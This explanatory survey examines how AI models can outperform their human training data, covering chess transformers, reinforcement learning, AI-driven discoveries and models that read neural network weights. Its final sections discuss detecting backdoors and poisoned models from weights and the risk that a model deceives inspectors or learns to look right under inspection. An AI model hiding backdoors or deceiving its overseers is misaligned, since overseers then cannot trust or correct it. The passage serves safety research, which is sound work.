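The simplest way a model can become more accurate than the people whose writing it learned from is by averaging out their errors. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if the three judges always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. If they were independent but each right only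 40% of the time, the majority would be right 35.2% of the time.

Specialisation helps because people tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the typical answer will sound like a hydrologist on questions about water and like an entomologist on questions about insects, and few people are both. It will also sound like an astrologer on questions about astrology, so specialisation helps only with subjects where the people who write the most also know the most.

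Cunningham uses "interpolation" to mean combining what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer. Cunningham had not found a clear example in language models. The closest was GPT-3's fairly good Catalan, although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text. The model could presumably answer questions in Catalan that speakers of other languages could answer but no Catalan speaker could.

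A model may also have different priors, or assumptions about which patterns are likely. Given the same astronomical records, it might find a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham points out that such knowledge could be easy to miss. If someone asked the model where Venus would be on 16 June, it would predict a contemporary astronomer's answer, but given the start of a log entry, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it would predict where Venus really was. This hypothetical case describes another way a model could hold knowledge that it does not state when asked.

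Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their judgements but cannot put into words. Many people can tell a good summary from a bad one without being able to write a good one. If a model learns to predict their judgements, its weights hold that knowledge, and developers can use the model to produce summaries that people would rate highly. Cunningham cites a study in which people preferred summaries from a model trained on human ratings over human-written summaries 70% of the time. The comparison may be unfair, since the human writers may not have aimed for what the raters wanted.

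These mechanisms can let a model outperform people to different degrees. A model can beat the average person fairly easily, and removing noise and combining specialities can be enough to beat the best single person across many subjects. Cunningham also defines a much stricter standard, beating the best person on every question. A model could meet it only through interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge, and in 2023 Cunningham found little evidence that any language model had done so.

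### A chess model that outplayed its training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used chess to test the removal of noise. Their method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among its possible outputs. The usual procedure raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always plays its most likely move.

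A low temperature acts like a majority vote. A model could learn how often the three judges gave each answer to each question. At a temperature of 1, it would copy a judge at random and be right 60% of the time, as the mathematical version of the ceiling argument requires. Near zero, it would always give the majority's answer and be right 64.8% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict the text of about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess website. They gave the models no board or rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

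At a temperature of 0.001, the chess models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. By the Elo formula, even a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. At high temperatures, the models did not play better than the players they were trained on. The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and since they blunder in different ways, the most popular move is usually not a blunder.

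The third model did not exceed a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a more erratic one rated 2000. Stronger players also agree more often. In common positions, the moves in the 1500 data varied less than those in the other two sets, so a vote could correct less. This explanation fits the theory, but three models are too few to confirm it.

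A rating of 1500 is also far below any master's. The models made better use of moves that weak players already knew, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing noise is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended this work to facts. They invented a network of people, places and other things with relations between them, and simulated experts who each knew some of these relations and were wrong about others. They then trained language models on paragraphs the experts wrote.

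In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, but the experts made independent mistakes. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the correct answer still got the most votes. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among such experts would be wrong more often than a single expert.

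Real people share misconceptions, so the researchers also tested specialisation. For two experts *a* and *b*, they proved that a model can beat both only if

average of (*rₐ* − *r_b*)(*gₐ* − *g_b*) > 0,

where *r* is how well each expert does on a question and *g* is how likely each is to be the one who wrote about it. In other words, experts have to write more about the subjects they know better. When simulated experts did this strongly enough and there were enough of them, the model became nearly perfect even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

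The hardest test required facts that no expert knew. For example, if one expert knows where a company has its headquarters and another knows who governs that city, nobody in the group may know who governs the city where the company is based. A model with a billion weights answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it scored over 60%, as expected given that transformers have trouble recalling two facts in a row.

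These answers meet Cunningham's strictest standard on a small scale, because the model answered correctly when none of the experts knew the answer. But anyone who read both experts' paragraphs could have worked out the same answers. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not cover the discovery of new skills.

### Learning from results

The first premise of the ceiling argument is that models learn only from what people produced. Developers have since made this largely untrue. The New Atlantis dates the change to ChatGPT in 2022, which OpenAI trained partly on people's ratings of its answers. Training on ratings still depends on what people can judge, but some answers can be checked without anyone's opinion, for example by running a program's tests or compiling a proof in Lean.

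Training on such results is a form of reinforcement learning. David Silver, who led AlphaZero's development, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI will surpass human knowledge this way. In their view, existing human data does not contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, so AI systems will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

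In a common version of reinforcement learning, a model writes several attempts at one problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward for all the attempts. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones score +0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

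AlphaZero became superhuman by learning from the results of its games. It could start from random play because even random moves sometimes lead to a win. But a language model with random weights would practically never solve a mathematics problem by chance, so developers first train it on human text. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning then adds knowledge or only makes the model better at using what it has.

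### New knowledge or better odds

The main evidence for the sceptical side comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single try at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the original models, called base models, caught up and then solved more problems. In one set, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries.

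If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. Training can improve a model's results with one try and worsen them with many, as an invented example with two problems shows.

| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average, one try | Average, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
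| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer find a solution that the base model could. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, they found at least one attempt with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that training on a stronger model's outputs, unlike reinforcement learning, let models solve new problems.

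However, a solution that appears once in 256 tries is a weak form of knowledge. Without a way to identify the correct attempt, the user gets it along with 255 wrong ones.

Later work supports the sceptics for models that already reason well. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the base models they were trained from, using eight tries per problem. When answers had a tight length limit, most of the change came from whether the model finished within it. When there was enough room, the trained models were right more often on problems that the base models could also solve. Problems that the base model got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. These small numbers are more convincing because eight failures is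 a lenient standard for calling a problem out of reach.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced most of the gain from reinforcement learning to a small fraction of the tokens a model writes. On 120 competition problems, reinforcement learning had raised a model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write, but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens, and accuracy rose to 18.4%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%. The base model could evidently do most of the work once a few tokens were chosen for it, though those few choices may matter more than all the rest.

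*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which methods a model had learned before reinforcement learning. The task was arithmetic with relabelled numbers. A model could reason forwards from the start or backwards from the result, and each method suited half of the problems. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, models that had learned only one method levelled off at 50–60% accuracy. Models that had learned both but at first chose between them at random reached at least 95% by learning when to use each, and no new method appeared.

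### Solutions that the base model never finds

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report a case that is hard to explain as a model just becoming more likely to give answers it could already produce. They took puzzles based on an old computer game about sorting robots and rewrote them in a programming language they invented, so no model could have seen it. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights never succeeded in 128 tries. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed because it had no successes to reward.

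The researchers then gave the model partial credit for each test its programs passed. Partial credit alone never produced many complete solutions, but it made them possible. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 training steps. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole family of puzzles, including those held out for testing.

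The model had learned a procedure that it could not carry out before and that no one had shown it, although people had supplied the partial credit. In separate tests with simulated bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks, but did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics.

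*KARL* (2026) reports that after three rounds of reinforcement learning, an agent that searches for information did better with two tries than its base model did with sixteen. Sixteen is far fewer than the hundreds of tries that Yue and colleagues allowed, so the base model might still have caught up with more.

A small experiment from November 2026 may explain much of the disagreement. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained models on games in which a key normally has an 80% chance of opening a chest on each try. In a few games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability of a changed lock is 21% after one failure and 57% after two, so a good player switches tools after the second failure.

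When this switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the original training games, reinforcement learning usually taught the models to switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, reinforcement learning never taught them to switch in 90 runs. Training even cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key. A rare solution can disappear from a larger model in the same way, which would account for the losses that Yue and colleagues found.

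Whether a run learned to switch depended on how many groups of attempts contained at least one in which the model switched and won. If a single attempt succeeds in this way with probability *q*, a group of *N* attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᴺ*. The chance that a run learned to switch was about one in ten with 10 expected successful groups, even with about 35, and nine in ten with 80. With 6,400 groups of 16 attempts, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 102 successful groups, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 gives only 10.

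By this account, a solution that is too rare to learn with a given amount of training can be learned with more. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues increased the training four- to eightfold, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before. Sun and colleagues' partial credit probably worked for a similar reason, by making successes common enough to reinforce. The principle may carry over to leading models, but the figure of 35 is unlikely to, because the largest model in the chest game had only 85 million weights.

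The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what a model has already learned. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains, even with 128 tries, only if earlier training had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of the model's ability. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) changed the order of training and found that when a model first studied worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning improved its results with one try but not with many. Without that stage, it improved results with one try and with many. Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from mathematics and programming, which human text covers thoroughly, and from models that had already seen many solutions.

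### Facts and long chains of steps

The case that reinforcement learning adds little is stronger for facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that it improved models' answers to factual questions by about 27% on average, without written reasoning, and attributed this to easier access to facts already in the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. The rewards also probably carried too little information to teach the models many facts. Marking an attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit, so 102,400 attempts provide at most 102,400 bits, enough for the details of about 2,150 of the invented people used to measure capacity.

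A few bits can matter far more when they select a method. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps in a row, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million tries. If training raises its chance of getting each step right to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. The base model was already able to take every step, but it would almost never have produced the whole proof.

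*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a process of this kind in an artificial task where a model simplifies strings of symbols by fixed rules. Reinforcement learning first made the basic steps more reliable. The model then began merging several steps into one and reusing the merged steps that worked. It eventually solved problems that the base model rarely solved even with far more tries. When a simpler method trained the model only on its own successful attempts, the model improved faster at first but then stalled, and it produced many invalid shortcuts.

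## Whether such knowledge is a route to superhuman capability

One idea is that a model could become superhuman by holding more knowledge than any person does. This may not be the only route, since reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while adding few facts to its weights. A separate idea, which could be right or wrong regardless of the first, is that people could become more capable by extracting knowledge from models and learning it themselves.

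### Memorisation without discovery

A large chatbot holds more facts than any person, which might let it notice connections that specialists miss. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that had memorised nearly everything people had written down had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice, for instance, that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure.

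Amodei replied that models drew the kind of connections an ordinary person would, but that their skill was "not quite high enough to put them together". He expected biology to benefit first, because discoveries there depend on knowing many things, whereas physics depends more on thinking up a formula. But he could not really say why the models' greater knowledge had not already given them an advantage. The economist Tyler Cowen quipped in 2023 that models probably had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), Cowen was less sure, and reported that Patel had still received no good answers.

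Part of the explanation may be how models recall facts. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and nothing leads a model to compare any particular pair unless a prompt or its own written reasoning mentions both facts. Patel's standard may also be too strict, since many people had seen accurate maps of Africa and South America before Alfred Wegener made the case for continental drift in 1912.

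### Discoveries by 2026

The puzzle is now out of date, because AI systems have made many discoveries. The August 2026 survey *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* checked whether the overall rate of public discoveries had changed, because the importance of individual announcements is hard to judge.

The clearest change was in software security. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, of which AI had found at least 18. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, the number rose from 9 to 36 by late June. Many of the new vulnerabilities were minor, and the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew much more slowly. In mathematics, monthly submissions of combinatorics papers doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists.

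The survey found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic progress, including the strength of Stockfish and the exponent for matrix multiplication. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered that exponent by 0.0024. Two months after the survey, OpenAI's method lowered it by about 0.12 in a single step, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Memorised facts can't explain this timing, since models had already memorised an enormous number in 2023. Li also found that newer models know about as many obscure facts as older models of the same size. *How much has discovery accelerated?* suggests that developers' shift from training on human text to training on checkable results may be responsible. Its other possible explanations are that spending on AI varies between fields, that some fields suit language models better, and that companies keep some discoveries secret.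 It does not try to decide between these explanations.

### What each ingredient adds

Several of the experiments described earlier changed one factor and left the others mostly unchanged. When Merullo and colleagues removed much of what a model had memorised, its logical reasoning barely got worse. Looping activations through the same layers helped models combine facts, as did writing out an intermediate fact, but looping didn't let them store more. One model solved puzzles it had never solved before after training on the results of its own programs. Gekhman and colleagues found that sampling 1,000 answers instead of one helped only a little.

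These results suggest that much of the recent progress came from better use of knowledge. They don't show that knowledge is unimportant, because every model had already learned a good deal before the experiment began. Merullo and colleagues' edit also made arithmetic worse, so knowledge and skill are not fully separate. Claude could hardly have combined the many tools in the Riemann proof without knowing them.

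Running many agents at once is partly a way to get more tries at a problem. If one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 independent agents will. This calculation leaves out that agents can also divide up a task. Extra tries help only if one of them is right and someone can recognise it. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the probe often could not help because none of the 1,000 answers was correct. Recognising a right answer is much easier in software security, where an attack works or fails, and in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof.

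Easy checking cannot be the full explanation, though, because most of the seven algorithm measures are just as easy to score and had barely moved by August. *How much has discovery accelerated?* calls this a puzzle, particularly because researchers had reported in January that a simple model improved the best known solutions to all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. Some progress may have happened in private, since AI companies have good reason to keep more efficient algorithms secret.

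### A small model that looks things up

If facts and reasoning are largely separate, developers could build a small model that reasons well and looks up facts. A model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into less than 2 gigabytes of ordinary storage. A database is also easier to correct than a set of weights. Merullo and colleagues' edited model supports the idea, since it still answered factual questions well when the prompt included the source text.

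A model with a search tool may not know what to look up. In Patel's example, a model that had read about one cause of a symptom would need some reason to search for the other. Claude's key idea for the Riemann proof was to use a chain of theta lifts, and a model that had never learned what theta lifts do would be unlikely to search for them. A small model with a good search tool could therefore do well on questions that a document answers, but less well at discovery. The size of that gap depends on how much a model must already know to search usefully. A rough knowledge of every field might be enough, and would take far less space to store than the details.

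### The argument for extraction

The case for extracting knowledge from models combines five claims: a model that outperforms people must contain knowledge they lack, this knowledge is separate from the model's search and speed, researchers can find it, people can learn it, and learning it is better than just using the model.

Goodfire claims that superhuman performance implies new knowledge. But a model can also outperform people by making fewer mistakes, as the chess transformers did when they beat the people they had learned from. Greater reliability can't explain how networks identify a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, however, because ophthalmologists didn't have that skill.

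Search is harder to rule out as the source of superhuman capability. AlphaZero is much weaker without it, and the result of searching one position may not correspond to any general idea. Still, the student networks in the grandmaster study learned to choose many of AlphaZero's surprising moves without searching. Researchers can test each model separately by measuring how much of its advantage remains without search.

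Finding new knowledge in a network is difficult because researchers usually recognise a feature by comparing it with labels, and there are no labels for things people don't yet know. Without them, researchers can mistake a meaningless connection for a discovery. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a much more hopeful view, in which interpretability turns a network into code that people can read, like a compiler in reverse. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but Olah thought researchers could produce it if they were willing to examine every neuron. Goodfire's decomposition of a small language model falls well short of this. But a partial reading can be enough to answer one question, as it was with the Alzheimer's classifier.

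People can learn at least some of what researchers find in a network, as the ophthalmologists did and the grandmasters probably did. But in both cases the researchers taught only what they had managed to isolate, which was probably the easiest part to learn.

The most serious objection is to the claim that people gain more by learning what a model knows than by using the model. A hospital that owns a good diagnostic network can run it on every patient, and it gains little if its doctors learn to do the same job less well. Chess players have a reason to learn from engines, but only because the rules forbid them to consult one during a game.

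Extracting a network's knowledge is more useful in science, where an explanation is often the goal. An explanation can show that a network is detecting the hospital rather than the disease. It can also lead to a simpler test, such as the short formula for Alzheimer's, or suggest an idea for a problem the model has never seen. Most of these benefits concern trust and further research more than immediate performance.

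None of the best-known cases supports all five claims. The retinal signs of a patient's sex were real and could be taught, but doctors don't need them to determine sex. The Alzheimer's measure could be useful but was not very new. AlphaZero's ideas surprised world champions, but nobody has tested whether learning them helps champions win more games.

### Microscopes instead of agents

Olah wanted to build some AI systems just to extract knowledge from them. As Hubinger reported the idea in 2019, a microscope AI would only learn to predict data, unlike an agent, which takes actions to reach a goal. People would then inspect what the microscope had learned and decide what to do. For example, a microscope version of Google Translate would give users the knowledge of language that translations depend on, rather than the translations themselves.

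In an earlier essay, which Hubinger quotes, Olah compared a neural network to a telescope. Looking through a telescope reveals something about the telescope but much more about the stars, and a scratch on the lens stands out. The comparison is too hopeful about how easily people can spot flaws. In the pneumonia study, the difference between hospitals looked like a sign of disease, and people needed other evidence to tell the two apart.

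Olah agreed that microscopes probably could not compete with agents, and so put more hope in other uses of interpretability. Microscopes might still succeed if AI researchers came to value understanding over benchmark scores, or if the leading group of developers was far enough ahead to use a slower method.

Seven years later, the leading companies all build agents. The retinal signs and the Alzheimer's measure did come from something like a microscope, since researchers trained a network to predict and then studied what it had learned. But these were single findings from specialised models. The Riemann proof came from a system that worked on a problem for weeks, and most of what people know about it comes from its output, not from looking inside the model.

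### Models as teachers

A language model can also explain things in conversation, and Kim and colleagues want models to teach people their concepts this way, without waiting for questions. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then set puzzles that lead step by step to a new idea. The four grandmasters had no such guidance and saw only moves. However, AlphaZero cannot talk, and a language model that can talk about chess may give a convincing reason for a move that had nothing to do with how it chose the move.

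The researchers also suggest combining conversation with direct intervention, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations. A researcher would switch off part of a model, ask the model what had changed, and compare its answer with the measured effect. A deceptive model would have to make its answers consistent with evidence it did not control.

These examples are still hypothetical. Hewitt and colleagues' experiments with new words are a step toward them, but mostly taught models concepts that people already had. It will also be hard to tell whether such teaching works. Students who ask different questions get different lessons, so researchers can't easily repeat a lesson or compare methods. Kim and colleagues suggest asking the model to end with a written summary that other people could check.

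### Language models that read weights

Extracting a network's knowledge would become far easier if another AI system could read its weights and report what they contain. In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this for small networks. Given a list of 17,253 weights, with no tools and no way to run the network, Astra identified the game the network played as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks.

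The announcement covered several quite different experiments. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) sorted them by the help Astra received.

| Task | Weights | Could use Python | Could run the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | No | No | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 correct |
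| Repair a controller for a stuck car | 172,000 | No | No, but saw a recording of the failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Name the language a small transformer learned | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 correct |
| Find which chatbot flatters its users | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns visible | 270 million | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 correct |
| Improve a chatbot's mathematics | 800 million | Yes | Yes | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

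Astra read raw weights unaided only in networks with up to 172,000 weights. A trillion-weight model is nearly 6 million times larger. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praises the researchers for releasing their complete logs but points out that some results rest on only three or four correct answers.

The improvement in mathematics is less impressive than it sounds. According to *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026), the chatbot had a specific fault that trapped it in loops during long answers. Astra's edit reduced the looping without teaching the chatbot any mathematics. Goedecke also argues that a good human researcher could have named the games. Each weight in the first layer connects to a known square of the board and a known kind of object, so a few lines of code turn the weights into a map. In the map for Breakout, the paddle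 is a line along the bottom.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tested this explanation in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra again named all the original games, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so it was not just guessing. They then trained networks on three other games. In one, the player whacks moles that pop up from nine holes. A briefly trained network had used only six of the holes, and Astra identified exactly those six.

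But Astra mostly missed how the games worked. It wrongly inferred that the player caught a mole by stepping on it, and in another game it missed that the target was firing at the player. In one of three attempts at a third game, it saw that the player never left the middle row and correctly inferred that "up" and "down" must fire shots. Astra could evidently use the weights to infer a rule that no map shows, but it seldom did.

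Astra read networks much better when a language model had written them. Astra had written a Breakout network that used only 815 of its 20,486 weights and worked like a set of switches. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated that network back into a short program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The programs also showed that the network ignored the bricks and only followed the ball. This comes close to Olah's compiler in reverse, but only because the network started as a compiled program. When Astra wrote a network for recognising handwritten digits, a task with no simple program, that network was right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network.

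Goworek and colleagues also looked for clues to where the ability came from. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models learned to write working networks without any change in how they split text into tokens. A new base model often brings such a change, so the ability probably came from further training of existing base models. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the pattern of new abilities appearing without much new stored knowledge.

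### Familiar names for unfamiliar things

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found a more serious problem with extracting new knowledge this way. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 for each, and asked what the classifiers had learned. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a famous collection of pictures in ten categories, Claude correctly named the collection and found that the output weights separated vehicles from animals.

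Ahmed then moved the vehicle categories to different outputs, which left the network just as accurate. Claude still found the two groups in their new positions, but it named the categories according to the usual order of CIFAR-10, so it described the outputs for automobiles and trucks as deer and horses. Claude made a similar mistake with a network trained on satellite photographs. It found a real feature that responded to green and favoured one output, but it called that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

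In both cases, Claude read part of the structure accurately and then supplied the meaning from memory. That is a reasonable way to recognise a familiar concept, but Claude would also give a familiar name to a concept that no person has, and nobody would have a label to check it against. Ahmed ran most tests only once. Claude also had no calculator, and a model with better tools might do better.

Training a model specifically to read weights can help. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to calculate a tiny transformer's output from its weights. The model failed when it had to do the whole calculation in one go, but it predicted the output of new transformers with 99% accuracy when it did only the multiplications and ordinary code handled the rest.

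The researchers then trained a reader to answer questions about harmless oddities in networks, such as unusually strong connections, and used its answers to look for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The reader's training included no backdoors, but it detected the standard kind with an AUC of 0.93 and a mixture that included disguised ones with an AUC of 0.81.

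At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the reader also flagged 20% of clean networks. If 1 network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the flagged networks would have one. The networks had only about 2,000 weights, and the reader detected signs that often accompany a backdoor without identifying what the backdoor did.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found a similar limit across 42 tasks. Leading models could read small networks and write simple controllers, but could not repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. In all these studies, the testers already knew what the reader should find, and reading weights has not yet produced a discovery about the world.

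### The safety case for extraction

Extracting knowledge from models could make AI safer by letting people use that knowledge without handing decisions to the models. A model used only as a microscope takes no actions, so it cannot pursue a harmful goal by itself. People who understand why a model gives an answer can also notice when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues worry that without better teaching, people will fall further behind the models they rely on.

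The tools for extraction can also uncover hidden problems. Hubinger reports that Olah most valued interpretability as a way to inspect a model before release and start again if something was wrong. Olah's team practised with an auditing game in which one researcher secretly altered a network and another had to find the change without looking at the network's mistakes. In one example, the altered network labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Inspection may sometimes be the only option, because work cited by Kabra and colleagues shows that some backdoors can be hidden so well that no practical amount of testing would trigger them.

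Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to produce gibberish after a particular keyword, and asked Astra to identify the altered model from its weights alone.

| How the researchers altered the model | Astra picked the right one |
|---|---|
| Poisoned text throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Poisoned text only at the end | 7 of 10 |
| An add-on that made it lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
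| An add-on with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32, or 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

Someone tossing a coin would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, but at least 23 of 32 only about 1% of the time. Astra could therefore detect some alterations, but it never found the keyword or worked out what an altered model would do. It would be useful for deciding which model to examine more closely, but not for declaring one safe.

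### The safety case against extraction

Better understanding of models can also help developers build stronger ones. Olah accepted this but expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. If engineers who understood their models could design better ones than automated trial and error produced, progress would speed up, but developers would also understand the resulting systems. If understanding didn't lead to better designs, interpretability would not speed up progress much. This reasoning assumes that the people who gain the understanding use it for safety as well as performance. Astra's edit to the looping chatbot is a small example of one language model improving another, which Goedecke says is why people found it exciting.

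Some knowledge is dangerous no matter who extracts it. In the 2023 interview, Amodei said that Anthropic had spent about six months working with specialists to study how someone might carry out a biological attack. He said that some of the necessary steps weren't in any textbook and were known only to people with practical experience, but that models could occasionally supply them. A method that turned a model's tacit knowledge into clear instructions would remove one of the obstacles to such an attack.

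Extracting knowledge by talking with a model also carries the risk that the model will mislead people, so Kim and colleagues prefer direct inspection when a model might be deceptive. But if another language model does the inspecting, people have to trust that model instead, and it may also be deceptive or simply mislabel what it finds.

Training a model to look understandable could make matters worse. Olah and colleagues suggested rewarding models for internal reasoning that people approve of when they inspect it, but warned that a model might learn to look right under inspection without being right. In the diamond example, a reporter that says what people would believe poses the same danger.

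Planting secrets in a model offers a partial defence, because researchers can check whether a teacher or an inspector reports them. Such tests are less convincing when the model can detect them, or when the knowledge in question is unlike anything people know how to plant. Extraction is safest where people can check the result without the model's help, as Delavari and colleagues did by measuring the blood vessels in new photographs.
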